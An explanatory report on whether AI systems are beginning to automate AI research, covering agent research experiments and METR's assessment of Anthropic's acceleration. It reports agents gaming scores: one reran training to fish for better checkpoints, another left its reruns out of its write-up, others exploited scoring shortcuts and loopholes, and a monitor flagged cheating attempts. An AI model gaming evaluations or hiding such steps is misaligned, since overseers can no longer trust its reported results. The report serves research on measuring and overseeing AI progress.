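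Experiments inside AI companies could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. A company could reduce the cost by varying AI labour instead of hiring people. This would also help measure AI's share in a composite measure of research effort. If doubling a team's AI labour, with the same people and computing power, raised its progress by only 10%, AI progress would be far from sustaining itself.

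A survey would be cheaper still. A company could ask its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the chips, and with twice both. If the answers were 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times, labour and chips would substitute for each other moderately well, with an elasticity of about 1. If they were 1.1, 1.1 and 2 times, adding more of one would help little without more of the other. Managers might well guess wrong, but they allocate chips every week, so even their rough answers would add something to the little data that Whitfill and Wu had.

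In practice, the supply of chips will probably keep growing. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data to help produce still better AI. A composite can take part in this loop just as well as an automated worker can, since customers don't care who did the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop, partly because they depend on construction, electricity and local consent to data centres.

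### How fast, and with how much warning

For a given *r*, automated workers are more likely than a composite to start a self-sustaining loop, because the returns aren't reduced by a fixed share of work that humans must do. They would also speed up research as soon as a company could run enough of them. Eth and Davidson guess that the time it takes software efficiency to double might fall from six months to one or two months, before any further acceleration.

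The later acceleration would also be faster with full automation. Suppose *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month on either route. With full automation, the doubling times would approach zero after about 9 months. With an AI share of 0.9, this would take about 22 months. Limits would intervene before doubling times reached zero in either case, but leaving the last tenth of the work unautomated would more than double the time available to respond. A composite would probably also start from a slower pace, which would widen the difference.

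A suite of services may give less warning than an automated worker, however. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies test new systems for the ability to do AI research autonomously. Such a test could detect an automated worker before it started work, but it could miss a suite altogether, because the suite's share might be above the threshold even if every service failed the test on its own.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI doing more of the work doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained improvement, and that a better component doesn't necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

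Eth and Davidson also recommend that companies measure the pace of their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. This measurement works for both routes because it doesn't depend on who or what produced the progress. It would also help most in Tadepalli's analysis, where knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. But it can show an acceleration only after it has begun, and small changes in doubling time would at first be hard to distinguish from noise.

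Outsiders can't rely on seeing the effects in ordinary products. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. The loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore makes visibility into the automation of research its first priority. For a composite, that would have to include seeing how quickly progress responds to additional AI labour while the number of people stays the same.

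## How agents do when they carry out research alone

In 2026, several groups gave AI agents research projects to carry out alone, a direct test of whether an AI system can replace a researcher. The agents mostly failed when they had to find something new and judge for themselves whether it was any good, but they sometimes did far better than people when they had a well-defined problem and a score to improve.

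### Questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. The agents therefore couldn't have seen the answers in training or looked them up. The researchers who wrote those papers set out the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent shadows a study that people have already done.

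One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to build a detector that flags when a model built for tables of data receives data unlike its usual input. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of credit for running the model and more for renting chips. They could search the web, delegate work to sub-agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline from five days to six, and ask for clearer writing.

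The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and experiments, to conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and to prose that was very hard to understand.

The engineering went well, though. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and put together complete manuscripts. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of 11 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

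The agents also began with sensible ideas, which the human authors said resembled their own early approaches. But the agent working on the detector tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small experiments. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for another approach it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

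Both agents kept asking for reviews. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human authors, such as that the agent had picked its examples by hand. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and found that both agents had used less than half of their model credit when they finished.

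### Rediscovering a training method

Agents did badly on Epoch AI's InnovationEval even though it gave them a number to improve, according to the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They had to invent a technique for post-training, the later stage of training that makes a raw language model more useful. The technique had to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

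Owen and Bye chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour) and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from luck. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye lowered the figure to 15%, while Fable 5's method achieved none of SDPO's gain.

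The luck came from repeating almost the same training run and keeping the best result. If identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average score about 1.5 points higher than a typical run, even though the method hasn't improved. The transcripts show that both models understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

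Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents mostly dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This may be because the agents had no score to inflate.

Owen and Bye also tested models with prior knowledge of SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but it still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild SDPO and stopped after several poor results. Fable 5 fell short even when it was given the paper. So the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as coming up with it. An agent told to remove near-duplicates from training data could similarly build a bad filter and wrongly conclude that the idea was worthless.

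### A paper accepted by a workshop

The AI Scientist, the system that goes from an idea to a finished paper, seems to have done better than this. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, and one passed peer review with a score above the acceptance threshold. They withdrew that paper, as agreed in advance.

The workshop reportedly accepted about 70% of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary papers would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.3³) of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly worse than we would expect from ordinary submissions. It still shows that an AI system can produce a paper that reviewers take seriously, which is remarkable.

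Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. This is a higher standard to meet, but people helped prepare the manuscript, review it and answer the referees.

Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer whose system writes papers cheaply could submit dozens and announce only the accepted ones.

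### Problems with a score

Agents have done much better when a computer could score each attempt. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. This is a small version of a problem that AI companies expect to face, when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score was

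performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher),

where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after training on correct ones.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap between the weak teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 of it in five days and cost about $18,000 in all. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the ceiling were 80%, the researchers' methods would bring the student to 64.6% and the agents' to 79.4%.

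The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents were also free to invent methods, while the people only tuned old ones. Some of the agents' inventions were quite simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the weak teacher was surest about and then on all of them, which recovered 0.68.

People also contributed more than the comparison suggests. They chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different starting direction. Agents without one soon converged on a few ideas and progressed more slowly.

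The results only partly carried over to new settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's judgements.

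The agents also found shortcuts. In the mathematics tests, the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so an agent could score well by choosing it, without using the weak teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main experiment on data about which chat answers people prefer, where such shortcuts were harder to find.

In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method, tested it on a small model, checked the score and tried again. It closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

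On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing a score, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method outperformed the best human proposal by only 20%. It sees the result more as evidence that Claude could find promising methods for people to refine than as the outcome of a direct contest. In that role, Claude would be part of a composite.

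A more realistic test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its safety training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 fixes in 60 hours. The best fix closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Anthropic didn't check whether such fixes would survive extensive further training. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the work on the ten behaviours.

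### Training a whole assistant

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a broader task. Ten agents, each running on a different company's model, received the same raw language model from NVIDIA, which had learned to predict text but not how to end an answer. Each agent had 144 hours, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit to turn it into the best assistant it could, though two joined about two days late. The instructions didn't specify which tests would be used on the finished models.

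NVIDIA had already made its own assistant from the same model, which served as the human comparison. All ten agents produced something that worked. The best assistant, trained by GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the raw model and NVIDIA's assistant across 12 tests, while the others closed 32% to 57%. In blind comparisons, people rated NVIDIA's assistant highest. After a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers, Astra's was level with it. (NVIDIA's assistant had its reasoning mode switched off, which made it more like the agents' models.)

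None of this required a new idea. All ten agents used public collections of instructions and answers for training, and six then used public data about which answers people prefer. Much of the difficulty was engineering. One agent struggled with memory errors for seven hours, then wrote its own training program, which ran about seven times as fast as the standard one.

As in the shadow evaluations, some agents were poor judges of when to stop. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours and 19 GPU-hours, when its assistant got 59 out of 60 on a test Gemini had written itself. People ranked that assistant seventh of the ten, but they preferred it to two whose agents had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours, so more computing wasn't enough to produce a better model.

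Huang and colleagues then gave the agents three more days and the record of how people had voted on their assistants. Eight of the ten agents narrowed the gap between their assistant and NVIDIA's in human ratings. The median gain was 28 points, enough to win about 54% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Scores on the other tests hardly changed. One agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its assistant to write more.

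The original instructions also didn't mention safety, which a human researcher would probably have asked about, and three of the first ten assistants gave more help with harmful requests than the raw model did.

### An agent that rewrites agents

The agents in RSI Arena trained a separate model, so they themselves didn't get any better. The company Weco AI has tried something closer to self-improvement. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system called AIDE², which rewrites agent software. This is the code around a language model that controls what the model sees, what it tries next and how it checks the results. The system works like this:

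1. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of the best research agent so far.
2. The rewritten agent works on a fixed set of AI tasks with a fixed budget.
3. The system scores its solutions on data that the rewritten agent hasn't seen.
4. If the average score beats the current best, the rewritten agent becomes the one to improve.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the original tasks. Weco was testing its own system, but the outside benchmarks make it less likely that the rewrites merely exploited quirks of the tasks Weco had chosen.

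For the feedback loop to work, improved research agents must also be better at improving research agents. The eight-day run couldn't test whether they were, because the staff's agent proposed every rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test, which consisted of six runs from the same starting point. One of the improved agents proposed the rewrites in three runs, and the staff's agent proposed them in the other three.

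After 50 rounds, the average scores were 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the staff's agent. The improved agent approached its final score after about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the staff's agent, so it may have been faster. But three runs each are too few to tell, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the agent's improvements had made it better at making further improvements. The language models inside the agents also stayed the same throughout, which limits how much the agents could gain from rewriting the surrounding software.

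### What a score does for an agent

| Experiment | Feedback during the work | Human comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues | Comments from AI reviewers | The authors' own papers, after months of work | 2 out of 6 |
| InnovationEval, Owen and Bye | A score | A published training method | 15% of its gain |
| Weak-to-strong training, Wen and colleagues | A score | 0.23, by two people in seven days | 0.97 |
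| Ten kinds of bad behaviour, Anthropic | A score | Researchers with up to eight hours and no second try | 96% of the gap on one behaviour, 26% on another |
| Training an assistant, Huang and colleagues | The agents' own tests, then people's votes | NVIDIA's assistant | 76% of the gap, then 87% |
| Rewriting agents, Srikanth and colleagues | A score | An agent developed over two years | Matched or beat it |

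Having a score helps agents, but it doesn't fully explain these results. The agents in InnovationEval had a score and failed, while those in RSI Arena did well without knowing how their models would be tested, possibly because well-known methods are enough to make a decent assistant, whereas InnovationEval required a new method.

Other evidence suggests that agents mostly recombine what they know. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions that agents produced for tasks in improving AI. Only three still counted as novel after a manual check, and agents that departed from standard techniques were more likely to have found a loophole in the scoring than a new method that worked. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the proposals for reducing flattery used a single published technique. Wen and colleagues' agents were more inventive, and succeeded in directions that the researchers had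 expected to fail. But each of their training runs took under two hours, so the agents had time to try many bad ideas.

A score also defines the problem. The agent that couldn't build a detector switched to asking whether a detector was possible, and it chose the data it would use to answer. An agent told to raise the performance gap recovered on a fixed dataset can't change the question or choose the data without cheating.

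Abandoning dead ends is easier with a score as well. The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on individual ideas too early and on the project as a whole too late. Small experiments make the first mistake likely. Suppose that removing near-duplicates really does raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 52%, and that the researcher tests both versions on 100 questions. If the two versions make unrelated mistakes, the standard error of the difference is

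√(2 × 0.25 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The better model will score lower more than a third of the time, and a hasty researcher would drop a good idea. With 10,000 questions this would almost never happen.

The second mistake was to keep polishing papers that every round of review had found inadequate. Better software might help. To avoid getting stuck, the final agent in Weco's experiment took its best solution so far every five steps and tried to improve it with a different strategy. But this approach relies on a score to identify the best solution.

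Poor judgement of quality is harder to fix. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations identified the most serious faults but listed them among many minor ones, and the agents treated all the faults as similarly important. Both agents also gave too much weight to the one lenient reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score, which developers could then use to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

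Until such a reviewer exists, people can supply the score. Wen and colleagues expect researchers to spend less effort proposing and testing ideas and more designing evaluations. An agent that spends five days on a problem someone else has defined and made measurable is much like one of Drexler's services, even though it makes thousands of decisions along the way.

### How much weight the failures can bear

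Two papers and one training method are a very small sample. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, the AI reviewers made many of the same criticisms, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them. The successes also come from small samples, and each agent in RSI Arena ran only once. In several of these experiments, companies tested their own systems.

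The human authors had months and used far more computing than the agents. The agents left most of their credit unspent, so the budget probably didn't limit them much, but it mattered in one case. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It had little money left by the time it began testing its best candidate on a larger scale.

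That repeat was mainly a check on the agent software. A bug in the original software had reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the persona agent's five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it knew about its project. The repeat used OpenAI's own software, Codex, and nearly all the same failures occurred. Still, two-thirds of the collaborators thought the software's limitations might explain a failed run, and AIDE² showed that rewriting agent software can noticeably improve results with the same model.

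The models are already out of date, which is the strongest reason for caution. By November 2026, Anthropic had reached Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have hurt its performance in InnovationEval. Newer models did better on it, but they had probably seen the answer.

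Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. Those tasks weren't whole AI research projects, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the newest models do research alone. A better test would give them questions from papers not yet published.

Open-ended research may also matter less than the design of these experiments implies. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on it, and how much comes from steadily improving well-defined scores. If most of it comes from improving scores, agents could speed up a laboratory considerably even if they never write a paper that NeurIPS would accept.

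## How fast laboratories move when people and AI work together

Agents that do badly at open-ended research on their own can still speed up a laboratory a great deal, because laboratories mostly use them alongside people. The best evidence of how much comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also thought that AI caused most of the acceleration, even though people still ran the research.

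### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff saw data on the main stages of training, the compute that went into each, and test scores for models Anthropic hadn't released. They also saw the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up and its forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed employees. METR called this access unprecedented, though The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL, but AI companies give it access to their models and credit for running them.

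The team hadn't expected much acceleration. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and some AI progress comes from ever larger training runs, so a company normally has to increase something else a lot to double its pace. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula converts researcher uplift into laboratory uplift, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The METR staff on the project still disagree. Most now think the pace has about doubled, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

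### Measuring the pace

Much of the public case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ordinary test scores are awkward for measuring pace, because they flatten out as models approach 100%. Epoch's index gets around this by using all the scores together to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*k* × (ability − difficulty))),

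where *k* measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *k* is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ten more points of ability raise its score to 73%, and the next ten raise it only to 88%, although the model has improved by the same amount on the index. The index can also compare models that took different tests.

METR estimates that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress on tests in one year as it previously made in two.

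The estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5, had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration obvious, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change.

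A single jump can look like a faster pace for a while. Suppose a company's models normally gain 10 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 9. That year's gain is 19 points, 1.9 times the normal rate, but the next year's is back to 10. Only later models can show whether the faster pace has lasted, and here those are Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out a single jump. METR has seen the scores, but outsiders can't run their own tests on the models.

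The estimate also depends on the starting date. Any series of test scores has bends, and an analyst who compares the slopes on either side of the sharpest one will tend to overestimate the change. October 2025 may be the right place to divide the series, but if an analyst chose it by looking at the scores, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the interval implies.

An acceleration of this size also has a precedent. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning. AI was giving researchers far less help at the time. A near-doubling of the pace can therefore come from a new way of training models, so it doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up the research.

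METR adds that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The finding also covers only "well-specified" tasks. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that a program or a language model can grade these tasks, unlike messier work that is harder to define. The difference can be large even in programming, where a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

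But the estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and it says AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute each year, but it was already doing so before the acceleration. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that these can't explain how long it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

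That 80% applies to the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI is responsible for 0.72 of it. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would have been 1.18. AI therefore makes the company's progress about

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 2.1 if it is 3.

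The research itself has probably sped up by more than this. Let *c* be the share of the old pace that came from larger training runs. Those runs didn't start growing faster, so progress from research must have risen from 1 − *c* to 1.9 − *c*. If *c* was one half, it rose from 0.5 to 1.4. Without the additional AI help it would have been 0.68, so AI roughly doubled it (1.4 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 2.06).

Greenblatt's formula converts these numbers into the uplift of a typical researcher. With the same compute, a laboratory uplift of 1.61 requires a researcher uplift of about 2.4, and a laboratory uplift of 2.06 requires about 3.7. Kwa had estimated about 2.5 by a different method, based on how much code Anthropic's staff were producing in the spring. The agreement is only slightly encouraging, because both calculations use guessed numbers.

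### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but it says some removals are hard even to describe without revealing the information.

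Outsiders can check whether the trend in released models' scores has changed, but they can't verify AI's share of the acceleration, or METR's finding that it saw no shortage of ideas, chips or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

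More disclosure might not have settled everything, because much of the undisclosed evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Still, METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious reason, because a list of what doubled Anthropic's pace would be very useful to its rivals. It also suited Anthropic's interests, as the company was about to sell shares to the public.

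In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Few readers of the public version would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discusses what this means for the company's safety thresholds.

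McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) listed a TechCrunch headline about Anthropic warning that it was very close to AI that builds itself. The headline may refer to the promised analysis, but it contains no figure to compare with METR's.

### Twelve times as productive

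Anthropic's employees think AI helps them far more than these calculations suggest. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was twice what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

If every researcher really were 12 times as productive, then by Greenblatt's formula the laboratory would be 3.9 times as fast with no extra compute, well above any speedup implied by the test scores. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't an equal gain for the company. For example, an engineer who finishes a twelve-hour task in one hour may then have to wait two days for chips.

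Earlier surveys at Anthropic had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing may have influenced the answers. Commenters on a LessWrong page kept by wunan also doubted an Anthropic system card in which the heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high answers. If five employees answer 1.5, 2, 2, 2 and 8, for example, the median is 2 and the mean is 3.1. A few very high answers may also have raised the average of 12 in the later polls.

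The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is METR's trial from early 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes how it worked. Sixteen programmers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects listed tasks they needed to do. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Most programmers chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

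The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it than without it. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. One of them, Quentin Anthony, compared using a language model to pressing a button that might solve the whole problem at once, which is more fun than the slow alternative even if it hardly ever works.

In that trial, people overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 (119 ÷ 80). If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their estimate of 12 would fall to 8, which is still implausibly high. So an error of this size can't explain the whole gap between the polls and the test scores. The trial is also weak evidence of how useful AI is now. Even at the time, IBM's Chris Hay said that the Claude 4 models were far better than the ones in the trial.

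METR has had trouble repeating the experiment. FeedBagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* lists an announcement from METR that data from August 2025 onwards gave an unreliable signal and that METR was changing the design. A trial like this gets harder to run as the tools improve. Programmers who depend on AI won't want to be randomly assigned to work without it, and if they don't take part, the trial mostly measures the people whom AI helps least.

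Researchers can also study records of what people do with AI, which doesn't require volunteers. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 transcripts of her colleagues' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to estimate an upper limit on their gains. It is hard to get more than an upper limit from such records. If Claude does a job in ten minutes that would have taken a person a day, it saves a day only if the person would otherwise have done the job, and often they wouldn't have. Anthropic studied 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025, and HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude was tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

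The various figures for Anthropic are easier to reconcile once we separate what they measure:

| Measure | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI, estimated by METR | 1.9 | Progress on tests since October 2025, whatever the cause |
| The same, counting only AI's 80% | 1.6 | What AI adds to the company's overall progress |
| The same, if half the old pace came from larger training runs | 2.1 | What AI adds to progress from research |
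| Kwa's estimate | 2.5 | A researcher's output in spring 2026 |
| Growth in code | 8 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| Staff polls | 12 | Employees' own productivity with the best internal model |

The numbers are lowest for the whole company and highest for a single person's impression of a day's work. Waiting for chips, checking results, doing extra tasks of little value and overconfidence could all produce this pattern. We shouldn't take the 12 as the speed of Anthropic's research, or conclude from a slowdown in early 2025 that AI does nothing for researchers in late 2026.

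### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic also classifies its research by how much Claude does without a person, on levels much like Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, with a person still supervising. A year earlier, staff said they could "fully delegate" up to 20% of their work, mostly tedious tasks (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because people may let Claude lead a task that they wouldn't hand over completely.

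The 26% is too small to explain the acceleration by itself. Suppose that the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, while everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the researchers would be

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as productive. Even this is generous, since somebody has to supervise. To reach an uplift of 2.4, the lower of the two figures implied by METR's estimate, people would also have to do the other 74% of their work about 1.8 times as fast. So if METR is roughly right, much of the gain comes from work that Claude helps with but doesn't lead.

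Anthropic's employees also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. This fits the results of the solo experiments, in which agents handled engineering well but judged the quality of their own research poorly.

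Even if the share of work that Claude leads reached 100%, research wouldn't be fully automatic. The measure is most useful for tracking how much work people hand over, and much less useful for measuring how much faster the laboratory moves as a result.

### An agent that fails half the time

OpenAI's two reports, from September and November 2026, give more detail on individual tasks. On research tasks that take a skilled person two to four hours, its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still be a good assistant if its failures are easy to spot, but it would be a very poor replacement for a researcher.

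A researcher who could do a task herself in three hours might instead give it to an agent, spending 30 minutes per attempt on instructions and checking. If every attempt has the same chance of success, she spends an average of 130 minutes (30 ÷ 0.23) with the March agent and 65 with the October agent, whose success rate is twice as high. The time she saves per task therefore more than doubles, from 50 minutes to 115.

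Now suppose that the check takes an hour, because the result is an interpretation of some odd data and no test can confirm it. With the March agent she would have spent over four hours, and it would have been quicker to do the task herself. With the October agent she needs a little over two. A kind of task can therefore go from not worth delegating to clearly worth it in seven months, while the agent still fails most of the time. (The calculation assumes that she can recognise a failure and that a second attempt isn't likely to fail for the same reason as the first. Both are doubtful when the task is hard.)

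The average also hides differences between kinds of task. To take invented figures, if agents attempted equal numbers of debugging jobs and experimental designs, and succeeded at 82% of the debugging and 10% of the designs, the overall rate would again be 46%, but the researcher would be left with nearly all the design work. OpenAI's account of its own staff suggests a similar divide, with agents strong at troubleshooting and researchers still confident that they are better at choosing a direction.

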